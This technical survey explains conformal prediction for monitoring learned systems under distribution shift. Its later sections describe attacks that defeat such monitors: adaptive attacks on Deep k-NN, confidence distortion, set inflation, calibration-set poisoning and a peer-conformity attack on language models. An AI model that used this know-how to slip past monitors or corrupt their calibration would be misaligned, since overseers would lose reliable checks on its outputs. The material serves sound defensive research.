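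A set also doesn't show which of its labels is most likely or how serious each mistake would be. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor examining a photograph of a patient's skin. Even if psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, following up on melanoma may be right because missing it would waste valuable time. The doctor could use calibrated probabilities to weigh the two risks, but a set containing both diagnoses doesn't include those probabilities. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. This gives a definite rule, but it may be too cautious for a doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks.

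Calibrating separately for each group of people can widen the differences in outcomes between groups when a person makes the final decision. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave participants prediction sets with equal coverage for each protected group, a proposed standard of fairness. Outcomes differed more between groups than with ordinary marginal coverage. This is likely because a group on which the model is less accurate needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. Making the sets equally large across groups reduced the differences, but coverage was no longer equal.

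## When operating conditions move away from past experience

All the guarantees so far require new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. Ordinary changes in operation can break this assumption even when nobody is manipulating the inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated an emergency brake that relied on a network to estimate the distance to a stopped car. The network had trained on images with light rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100), and its average error on test images of this kind was 0.56 metres. The simulated rain affected only the images, not the road surface or the brakes. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

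In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. More rain or a new camera usually has this effect. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. If the hospital starts treating older patients, that is a covariate shift. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the same record now means a higher risk, which is a concept shift.

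Video breaks exchangeability even in constant weather, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. Ten thousand frames from ten drives contain far less information about road conditions than ten thousand unrelated photographs, so the usual formula overstates how precisely they determine the threshold. Lin, Dutta and colleagues avoid this problem in the calibration set by taking one random moment from each recorded run (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025). If the runs are exchangeable, a random moment from a new run is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Errors can still cluster, so an average error rate of 5% could mean that every frame is wrong in one drive out of twenty.

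### Betting against the p-values

Suppose the system learns each true label, computes its smoothed p-value and then adds the example to the calibration set. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale checks this by betting against it. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each example, chooses a function $h$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The p-value $p$ then multiplies the capital by $h(p)$. Prinster and colleagues use

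$$h(p)=1+b\,(p-0.5),\qquad b\in\{-1,0,1\},\qquad M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}h_i(p_i).$$

With $b=-1$, the bettor gains from small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values really are uniform, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. A large capital is therefore evidence that conditions have changed. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise:

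$$\Pr(M_t\ge c\ \text{for some }t)\le\frac1c .$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches 100. In a fair game, stopping can't raise the expected capital above 1, and the capital is never negative, so the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1/100. If conditions never change, a system that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of *ever* raising one, however long it runs. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often conditions change, so it isn't necessarily 99%.

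If a change pushed every p-value down to 0.05, the capital would pass 100 after 13 examples. But a bettor who always bets on small p-values typically loses about 4% of the capital on each ordinary example. After 1,000 ordinary examples, almost no capital would be left, and a later change would take a long time to detect. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a strategy that spreads the capital over the three values of $b$ and keeps moving it between them.

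Another option is to give up a guarantee that covers the whole run. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in effect starts a new bet with a capital of 1 at every step, and raises an alarm when the total capital reaches $c$. When nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $c$ examples. Prinster and colleagues set $c$ to 20,000 in their tests. At 20 frames a second, this guarantees an average of only about 17 minutes between false alarms, so a car would need a higher threshold.

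The guarantee depends on the calibration set growing. With a fixed set, all the p-values share its sampling error, so over a long run the capital can grow even though nothing has changed. The test also needs the true labels, unless the score uses only the input. With such a score, the test can detect heavy rain but not a concept shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar camera images

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors that use only camera images. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. The nonconformity score is the squared difference between the image and the reconstruction, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. The encoder produces a probability distribution over codes, so the detector can draw $N$ codes for each frame and compute $N$ p-values. The other detector uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), in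 which a network maps familiar images close to a central point. The score is the squared distance from that point, and the detector uses the p-values of the last $N$ frames.

Both detectors combine the p-values with the bet $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, averaged over all values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 1:

$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}\kappa\,p_k^{\kappa-1}\,d\kappa .$$

The SVDD detector raises an alarm when the logarithm of $M$ exceeds a threshold. At each frame, the autoencoder detector adds this logarithm to a running sum and subtracts a constant, resetting the sum to zero if it becomes negative.

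Cai and Koutsoukos limited the SVDD detector to a short window because the capital $M$ would otherwise keep growing on familiar video. They assume that frames within the window differ mainly through random noise and are exchangeable. However, the guarantee also requires the frames to be exchangeable with the calibration images, and ten views of one scene are not. If a slightly unusual scene gives all ten frames a p-value of 0.05, $M$ reaches about 2,100, even though one familiar scene in twenty is at least this unusual. Ten reconstructions of a single frame have the same problem.

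Ville's inequality therefore doesn't limit the false alarms of these detectors, and Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by search. For a window of ten frames, the SVDD thresholds corresponded to capitals of about 160,000 and 1.2 million. The test consisted of 200 simulated braking runs, of which 92 included rain heavier than in training. Neither detector missed any of these 92. Each row of the table covers two choices of threshold:

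| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 familiar runs | Average delay (frames) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0–2 | 17.9–19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 18.7–19.3 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0–2 | 17.6–18.5 | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1–2 | 15.1–20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0–1 | 14.4–17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0–1 | 12.0–13.3 | 2.2 ms |

SVDD with 20 frames performed best, making no mistakes at the higher threshold, with an average delay of 13.3 frames, or 0.66 seconds. At 95 km/h, a car covers 17.5 metres in that time. The autoencoder with $N=20$ is too slow for this system, because a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.

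These results may be somewhat optimistic, since Cai and Koutsoukos don't mention using separate runs to choose the thresholds. Even if they did, zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. Other kinds of novelty are also harder to detect than simulated rain. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a combined detector that learned from airport images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles and then had to recognise people as unfamiliar. The area under its ROC curve was about 0.85, so the detector rated a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one about 85% of the time.

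Later detectors listed by Vanderbilt University give more information about an alarm. One, by Ramakrishna and co-authors in 2021, identifies which image feature probably caused it. Another, by Cai and co-authors, uses the network's output as well as its input.

An input can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. Lin and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and then changed the physics of the simulation. With a heavier or lighter pole, the movements often differed greatly from those in training, but on average the controller still kept the pole upright. A detector that reacts to any change would raise needless alarms in such cases.

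### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble current inputs. Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proposed this in 2019. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of inputs when the calibration set was collected and $g(x)$ the density in operation. Each input gets the weight $w(x)=g(x)/f(x)$, and the p-value becomes a weighted share:

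$$p_w(y)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge S(x,y)}w(X_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)} .$$

When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary p-value. With the correct weights, the proof works as before, except that the new example's chance of being a particular member of the bag is proportional to that member's weight, rather than the same for every member.

Suppose a fifth of the original images were taken at night, compared with three fifths in operation. Night images then get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and day images a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In the earlier example with 19 calibration signs, let the four with the highest scores be night images. Their total weight is 12, and that of the 15 day images is 7.5. If the new image was also taken at night, the p-values change as follows:

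| Proposed label | Ordinary p-value | Weighted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.35 | 16/22.5 = 0.71 |
| Right turn | 0.15 | 9/22.5 = 0.40 |
| Slippery road | 0.05 | 3/22.5 = 0.13 |

At ε = 0.1 the prediction set now contains all three labels instead of two, because the night images in the calibration set were harder to classify. The new image's own weight also raises every p-value. For a kind of input that never occurred in the calibration data, $f(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite, so every p-value is 1 and the set contains all the labels.

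In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights. They can do this by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels from operation. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability $q$ of being new, the estimated weight is $q/(1-q)$. This method is difficult to use for images because a classifier can often separate the two groups almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses high-dimensional inputs such as images by regularising the likelihood ratio used as the weight.

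If the weights are wrong, the coverage guarantee holds for the assumed mix of inputs rather than the real one. If the engineers estimate the weights from separate data, the total variation bound given earlier applies to the assumed and real mixes. Suppose they assume that 60% of images are taken at night, but the true share is 80%. The distance is 0.2, so at ε = 0.1 this general bound allows an error rate of 30%. In this example, however, the error rate can be at most 13.3%. The night error rate can't exceed 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%, because the error rate for the assumed mix would then be above 10%. The overall rate is highest if all the errors happen at night, which gives 0.8 × 16.7%, or 13.3%.

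Correct input weights also don't help against a concept shift. If a country changes the meaning of a sign, the images can look exactly as before, so all the weights stay at 1 while the network's answers become wrong.

### Raising an alarm only when reweighting fails

WATCH combines reweighting with a martingale to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm about changes it can't correct. It starts with a main martingale, which is an ordinary one for labelled examples, and a second one that uses only the inputs. When the capital of the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts estimating weights, and the main martingale switches to weighted p-values. These are uniform if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, at least one of these conditions has failed.

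If both martingales have risen, the cause is probably a covariate shift too extreme to correct, whereas a rise in only the main one probably comes from a concept shift. This diagnosis would be less reliable if both kinds of shift happened at once.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data from a US survey of medical spending, in which the mix of people changed harmlessly after the 500th of 3,000 test examples. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, although coverage stayed above its 90% target. WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals, kept the target coverage and raised no alarm. In a test with photographs, slightly brightening just under half the images set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH. WATCH did raise an alarm when 70% of the images were strongly brightened.

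The concept-shift experiments measured how many labelled examples each method needed before raising an alarm. Every method in the table was limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking missed labels directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Martingales react faster because they use the whole range of p-values, while direct tracking records only whether each prediction set missed its label. WATCH was no faster than the ordinary martingale, so the benefit of weighting is avoiding needless alarms. The speed advantage over direct tracking was much smaller under the weaker guarantee of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and it disappeared for bicycle hire, where the average delays were 156 and 154 examples.

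Early versions of *WATCH* wrongly claimed that p-values with the correct weights are always independent, and a later revision includes a counterexample with three observations. Prinster and colleagues found the error while reviewing the theory with the language model Claude Opus 5. Their corrected theorem adds the condition that a new example may depend on which examples came before it, but not on their order. Successive video frames fail this condition because each frame resembles the one just before it. WATCH also stops adding examples to the calibration set once it starts to adapt, which saves computation but means that Ville's bound is no longer exact.

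### Adjusting the significance level after each prediction

Reweighting requires an estimate of how the inputs have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by using feedback from past errors. Let ε be the target error rate, $\varepsilon_t$ the significance level at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. After each step,

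$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.001. The level stays the same on average when one error occurs for every nine correct sets. The level can leave the range from 0 to 1, so the method returns all labels if the level is 0 or lower, and none if it is 1 or higher.

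This keeps the long-run error rate near ε for any sequence of inputs, even a deliberately chosen one. The proof first shows that the level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the level is at or below 0, the set contains every label, so there is no error and the level rises. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, so the level never falls below $-\gamma$. A similar argument shows that it never rises above $1+\gamma$.

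Adding up the updates over $N$ steps gives

$$\varepsilon_{N+1}=\varepsilon_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t),
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{err}_t-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_{N+1}}{\gamma N}.$$

Since $\varepsilon_{N+1}$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$,

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{err}_t-\varepsilon\right|\le\frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{\gamma N}.$$

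With a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the gap is at most 0.91/100, or 0.0091. Only an excess of errors matters for safety, and that excess is at most $(\varepsilon_1+\gamma)/(\gamma N)$, or 0.0011, so the error rate can't exceed 10.11%.

### What the long-run bound leaves open

Barber and Tibshirani call this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that the proof relies only on how the predictor behaves at levels of 0 or below and 1 or above. The trivial procedure that lists all labels nine times in ten and none the tenth time therefore meets a 10% error target here too.

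The update rule can produce this useless pattern by itself. For example, a predictor might be so bad that it returns an empty set at every level above 0. If the level starts at 0.1, the predictor makes 12 errors in a row, which lowers the level to −0.008. It then lists all labels for nine steps, until the level is back above 0, and makes one error. These ten steps repeat forever. After 10,000 steps the error rate is 10.1%, within the bound. Engineers therefore have to measure set sizes separately.

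With a reasonable predictor, the rule can work well even without conformal p-values. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström tested it on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, in their original, non-exchangeable order. With conformal p-values from a nearest-neighbour score, the error rate was 10.0%, and the sets contained 0.04 wrong labels on average. With a simple threshold on the share of neighbours with each label, the error rate was 9.2% and the average was 0.05 wrong labels, with much less computation.

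The rule also reacts slowly if an easy period has raised the level. After 400 steps without an error, the level in the example is 0.5, and the method can then make 56 errors in a row before it lists all labels. A larger step size shortens this delay but makes the set sizes fluctuate more. Later methods, such as the one in Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjust the step size during operation. Another successor, conformal PID, generalises the rule with ideas from industrial controllers.

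All these methods need the true label soon after each prediction, so they don't suit a sign reader on the road. They work better for forecasts of movement, where the car only has to wait to see what happens.

### Predicting collisions of a race car

Lin and colleagues applied the rule to such forecasts in 2025. Their monitor predicts the positions of a simulated race car and the surrounding vehicles over the next five steps. It takes the smallest predicted distance between the car and any other vehicle, subtracts a required distance of 5.4 metres, and raises an alarm if the result is smaller than a safety margin. Five steps later the true distance is known, and the adaptive rule adjusts the margin.

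Poor forecasts widen the margin, which causes many false alarms. The monitor therefore also uses incremental learning. It saves the movements it predicted badly, groups similar ones, and trains an additional predictor on each group. Later, it selects the predictor whose group best matches the current movements, so it can learn new situations without losing accuracy in old ones.

The race-car predictor was trained with one other vehicle on the track, and the hardest test had five. A second study used a small simulated car that uses laser distance measurements to steer through corridors. In the test shown here, five of its 21 laser beams were missing. Recall is the share of required-distance violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

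| Method | Race car: recall / precision | Corridor car: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 82% / 71% | 48% / 100% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 90% / 67% | 56% / 85% |
| Adaptive rule | 97% / 54% | 56% / 92% |
| Adaptive rule and incremental learning | 98% / 59% | 94% / 76% |

For the race car, ordinary conformal prediction had a coverage target of 90% but reached only 64% with five other vehicles. Even with one vehicle, as in training, coverage was 83%. Lin and colleagues also tested a robust version that assumes a limit on the size of the shift. For the race car, its guarantee required a total variation distance of at most 0.03 between old and new scores. The estimated distance was 0.16 in familiar conditions and 0.45 with five vehicles, so the guarantee applied in neither case.

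The adaptive rule kept its coverage within the theoretical bounds in both studies, but it still missed 44% of the violations for the corridor car. A monitor can reach its average coverage mainly in the straight sections, where violations are rare. Incremental learning raised recall for the corridor car to 94% because it improved the forecasts. It lowered precision from 92% to 76% for that car but raised it slightly for the race car.

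The long-run bound is also loose for runs this short. Lin and colleagues used a step size of 0.005, and the corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps. With a target error rate of 10%, the upper bound for a single 200-step run is 20.5%.

Feedback in these studies was also more reliable than it would be on a road. Lin and colleagues assumed that the monitor knows the positions of the car and all obstacles without error. A real car must estimate these positions with its own sensors and detection networks, and heavy rain could distort both the forecast and the estimates used to correct it.

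## What an attacker can do to the confidence level

An attacker chooses an input because its score is misleading, whereas rain or a new camera changes the inputs without regard to the confidence level. Results averaged over ordinary inputs therefore poorly predict how the monitor will treat the attacker's input.

### Where the coverage proof stops

The coverage proof requires the true label's score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose an attacker compares many altered versions of a road sign and keeps the one whose true label scores highest. That score will tend to rank near the top. Nobody selected the calibration images in this way, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new image.

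How much coverage an attack removes depends on how far it can raise the true label's score. Let $S$ be that score before the attack, $q$ the threshold and $G$ the largest increase possible within the perturbation budget. The true label stays in the set under the worst attack only if $S+G\le q$, which gives an identity derived in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026):

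$$\text{lost coverage}=\Pr(q-G<S\le q).$$

In the example with 19 calibration signs, the threshold at ε = 0.1 was 0.76. If an attacker can raise every score by 0.40, any sign that started above 0.36 loses its true label. Five of the 19 calibration scores are above 0.36, compared with one above 0.76. A larger calibration set would make the threshold more precise but wouldn't reduce $G$, which ordinary calibration doesn't measure.

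An attacker may have one of several aims:

- a wrong label that the monitor accepts, so that the system acts on it
- an unchanged label with a distorted confidence, so that the system relies on its worst predictions
- prediction sets so large that the system keeps raising alarms
- a corrupted calibration set, which distorts the confidence level of every later prediction

### Early results for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

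Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which compares an input with training examples in every layer, was meant to expose wrong labels through low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel first tested it with three standard attacks. The attacks targeted the network and took no account of the neighbour search. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images, for the network alone and then with the neighbour search:

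| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% | 12.3% / 22.3% |
| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (seeks a small change) | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

The first two attacks could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.25 for digits, 0.05 for house numbers and 0.1 for signs. Accuracy remained low under the iterative attack, but credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked signs. The plain network often gave its wrong labels a softmax probability above 0.9 under the first two attacks.

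Papernot and McDaniel also tested an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the training set alters an image so that its first-layer embedding matches that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of digits with a maximum pixel change of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers with a maximum of 0.1. They did not regard this as a plain failure of their method, because the successful images they displayed were either ambiguous or appeared to show the wrong digit to a person as well. Their argument depends on this attack being close to the best available.

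### A stronger adaptive attack

It was not. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for handwritten digits with the same network design, 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images. Their attacker knew everything about the defence, including the network's weights, the training set and the calibration set.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
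|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Earlier adaptive attack | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| New attack | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Earlier adaptive attack | Euclidean length of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| New attack | Euclidean length of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

The mean credibility for the attacks includes only images that got a wrong label. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 would give a length of 5.6, so a limit of 3.5 allows less change overall but lets the attacker change a few pixels by much more than 0.2. With a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

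The earlier attack was weak because it tried to match the first layer closely, which an attacker doesn't need to do. The method adds up neighbours over all four layers. Suppose all 75 neighbours in the first layer have the correct label and all 225 in the other layers have the same wrong one. The wrong label then has a nonconformity score of 75 and the correct label 225, so the method predicts the wrong label. In the examples Sitawarin and Wagner displayed, most first-layer neighbours still had the correct label, while almost all last-layer neighbours had the wrong one. The disagreement between layers that Papernot and McDaniel had predicted lowered credibility but didn't prevent the error.

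A monitor that searches only a late layer, like those of Boursinos and Koutsoukos, would probably have found almost complete agreement on the wrong label. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test such a monitor, but they attacked a neighbour search on raw pixels. With a maximum change of 0.2, its accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14%. A Euclidean attack reduced it to 9.89%, but the changes were three times as large as the smallest ones that defeated the deep version completely. Embeddings make distances more useful for ordinary images, but they may also let an attacker move an image far in the embedding space by changing its pixels only slightly.

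Some of the altered digits might mislead a person too. Several 4s had a closed top and resembled 9s, and one 3 looked close to an 8. This was more common with the Euclidean limit, where the attack often altered individual strokes. With the per-pixel limit, the changes usually spread over the whole image without noticeably affecting which digit it showed. The fall to 17.44% under the per-pixel limit is therefore better evidence against the method than the fall to 0.59% under the Euclidean limit, even though the second figure is lower.

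### What a credibility threshold costs

Most attacked digits still had a credibility below 0.1, so rejecting every prediction below that threshold would reject most of them. Sitawarin and Wagner found that this also reduced accuracy on clean digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, with rejected digits counted as errors.

Credibility is a p-value, so with a classifier that is nearly always right, a threshold of 0.1 rejects close to 10% of clean images, or somewhat fewer if many scores are tied. Improving the classifier doesn't prevent these rejections.

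The threshold also missed 28% of the attacked digits when the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.2. When the limit was 0.3, every attacked digit was mislabeled, and the monitor would have accepted 43% of these wrong labels. Raising the threshold to 0.38, the mean credibility in the strongest Euclidean test, could make the monitor reject up to 38% of clean digits.

These figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the attack searched for small changes and did not try to maximise credibility. An attacker who did could probably get more digits past the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility more robust than a softmax score for detecting attacks.

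### Measured coverage under attack

Prediction sets from ordinary conformal prediction can lose the true label even when nobody optimises the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* tests this with language models trained to sort records of network traffic into five classes. A sender controls some features of a record, such as the number of packets. The experiment changed these features at random by up to 0.15 on a normalised scale, without using any information about the classifier. The coverage target was 95%, with 300 clean records for calibration:

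| Collection of traffic records | Ordinary threshold | Reweighted calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% |

Reweighting didn't solve the problem, probably because the altered records were so easy to tell from clean ones that the weights became extreme. With changes of up to 0.30, coverage for RT-IoT2022 after reweighting was 16%, 73% and 64% in three runs.

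A better-informed attacker did more damage. This attacker knew the true label and could see the classifier's scores for 20 altered versions of each record, but did not know the weights or the conformal threshold. On RT-IoT2022, the accuracy of three language models fell from over 99% to between 5% and 12%, and coverage fell to between 0% and 0.6%.

Calibrating on randomly altered records restored coverage to about 95% when the test records were also altered randomly. For CIC-IDS-2018, however, the sets then contained more than four of the five labels on average, and the attacker with access to the scores still reduced coverage to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another. All these figures come from altered records that were internally consistent, but a sender may not be able to produce real traffic that matches them.

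Image classifiers show a similar gap when the attack in operation is stronger than the one used in calibration. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 calibration photographs with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255. With a coverage target of 90%, a vision transformer with ordinary training had coverage of 93.0% under a test attack of 2 steps, 89.3% at 8 steps and 85.2% at 14 steps. The sets contained about eight of the ten labels throughout. Eight labels picked at random would cover 80%, so the sets were of little use even when coverage was on target.

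One of their results also shows that training against a strong attack does not always prepare a network for a weaker one. After training on images attacked at a strength of 12 steps, coverage was 92.0% under a test attack of 14 steps but only 70.7% under one of 2 steps. This is possibly because both training and testing used a one-step attack method, and a network can learn to recognise the traces it leaves. Qian and Xing's theory predicts the opposite trend, so engineers should measure coverage at weak attack strengths too.

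Average coverage can also hide an attack on selected inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports this for language models answering four-option questions. When the models' peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to a targeted group of questions, overall coverage stayed at 76% but coverage within the group fell to 47%. The attacker didn't need to know the correct answers. In one version, an attacker who saw only the prediction sets targeted the questions with the largest sets and reduced coverage on them by 37.9 percentage points.

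These results used the hinge score. The APS score showed no comparable loss, but only because its prediction sets contained nearly all four options, so no answer could drop out.

### Distorting confidence without changing the label

An attack can change a network's confidence without changing any of its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a network's confidence in its correct predictions and raised it in its wrong ones. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have detected the attack.

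They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and considered two attackers. One had full knowledge of the network. The other saw only its predicted labels and used ten other networks as a substitute. Budgets are the largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure the damage, suppose a system accepts only its most confident predictions. The table gives the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every share the system might accept:

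| Network | Accuracy | No attack | Labels only, 0.005 | Labels only, 0.05 | Full knowledge, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 55.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 55.3% |

If confidence had no relation to correctness, the averages would be about 24% and 22%. In most of these tests, an operator would therefore have done better to accept predictions at random. In the last column, almost all of EfficientNetB0's most confident fifth of predictions were wrong, although 77.7% of its predictions were right overall. The attacker who saw only labels harmed ResNet50 more, probably because the ten substitute networks were also ResNet50s.

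The probabilities also got worse. For ResNet50, the average logarithmic penalty used in training rose from 0.96 to 2.49 under the labels-only attack with a budget of 0.05.

Other ways of estimating confidence helped only partly. With the same budget, the average error rate for an ensemble of five networks rose from 6.4% to 29.1% when the substitutes had different designs, and to 38.1% when they had the same design. One version of SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to reject, had an error rate of 0.67% among the images it accepted. An attacker with full knowledge and a budget of 0.005 raised that rate to 8.29%.

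A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, far less than the 8 steps common in tests of attacks on labels. Galil and El-Yaniv also report damage at 0.0005, about an eighth of a step. Saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would erase most of a change this small, so the attacker would need access to the pixel values inside the computer.

It is harder for an attacker to know which predictions are correct. The attacker might learn this from another accurate network, or might not need to know it. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, an attacker who wants a lender to lose money raises the confidence of every approval.

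The cited work did not test conformal prediction, but changes in confidence can also affect a conformal monitor that uses a softmax score. Raising the confidence in a wrong label can remove the true label from the prediction set, so the system accepts the error. If an attacker instead lowers the confidence in a correct label, other labels can enter the set and raise an alarm.

### Sets too large to use

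An attacker can disable a system without making its predictions wrong. If every prediction set contains several labels, the car or robot must keep falling back on its other controller.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack to make prediction sets as large as possible. The attacker knows the network and the true label but not the significance level. In tests with a 90% coverage target, the attack could change pixel brightness by up to 8 steps. Even for a classifier trained on attacked images with a method called MART, the average set grew from 1.3 to 5.4 of the 10 CIFAR-10 labels, and from 8.7 to 35.4 of the 100 CIFAR-100 labels. A standard attack on accuracy produced average sets of 5.2 and 35.2 labels, so targeting set size added little in these tests.

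Coverage stayed near 90% because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration and test images in the same way, which kept them exchangeable. In operation, the engineers would usually have calibrated on clean images, so an attack that spreads probability evenly over the labels could produce either kind of alarm. At a threshold of 0.76, with three labels at one third each, every hinge score is 0.67 and the prediction set contains all three labels. With ten labels at 0.1 each, every score is 0.9 and the set is empty.

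### Tampering with the calibration set

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter up to $m$ calibration inputs, each within a perturbation budget, but not their labels. To reduce coverage, the attacker makes the calibration examples look less strange, so that ordinary inputs look too strange by comparison.

An attacker who can freely change the scores of $m$ of the $n$ calibration examples can lower average coverage by $m/(n+1)$. In the example with 19 signs, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.76. If the attacker makes the two largest scores very small, the threshold falls to the original 16th smallest, 0.46, and average coverage falls from 18/20 to 16/20, or from 90% to 80%. With 1,000 calibration examples, altering 20 can lower it by two percentage points. A test on 1,000 clean images might not reveal this, since measured coverage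 would vary by about 1.3 points even without an attack.

An attacker may need to alter only a few examples to enlarge the prediction sets. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, the attacker controls it after raising $n-k+1$ scores above all the others, and can then make every set contain every label.

| Calibration examples | ε | Altered examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1 | 2 |
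| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 4,800 | 0.01 | 48 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1 |

A stricter error rate puts the threshold closer to the largest calibration score, where a few extreme examples have more influence. An engineer who asks for 99.9% coverage with the minimum number of examples therefore depends on every one being genuine. A labelling mistake could have the same effect as an attack. These figures are a worst case, because a perturbation budget may prevent the attacker from moving a score that far.

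*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers tampering with the training data, which can change the network and its scores before calibration begins. It calls prediction sets "coverage reliable" if the attacker can't remove labels from them, and "size reliable" if the attacker can't add any.

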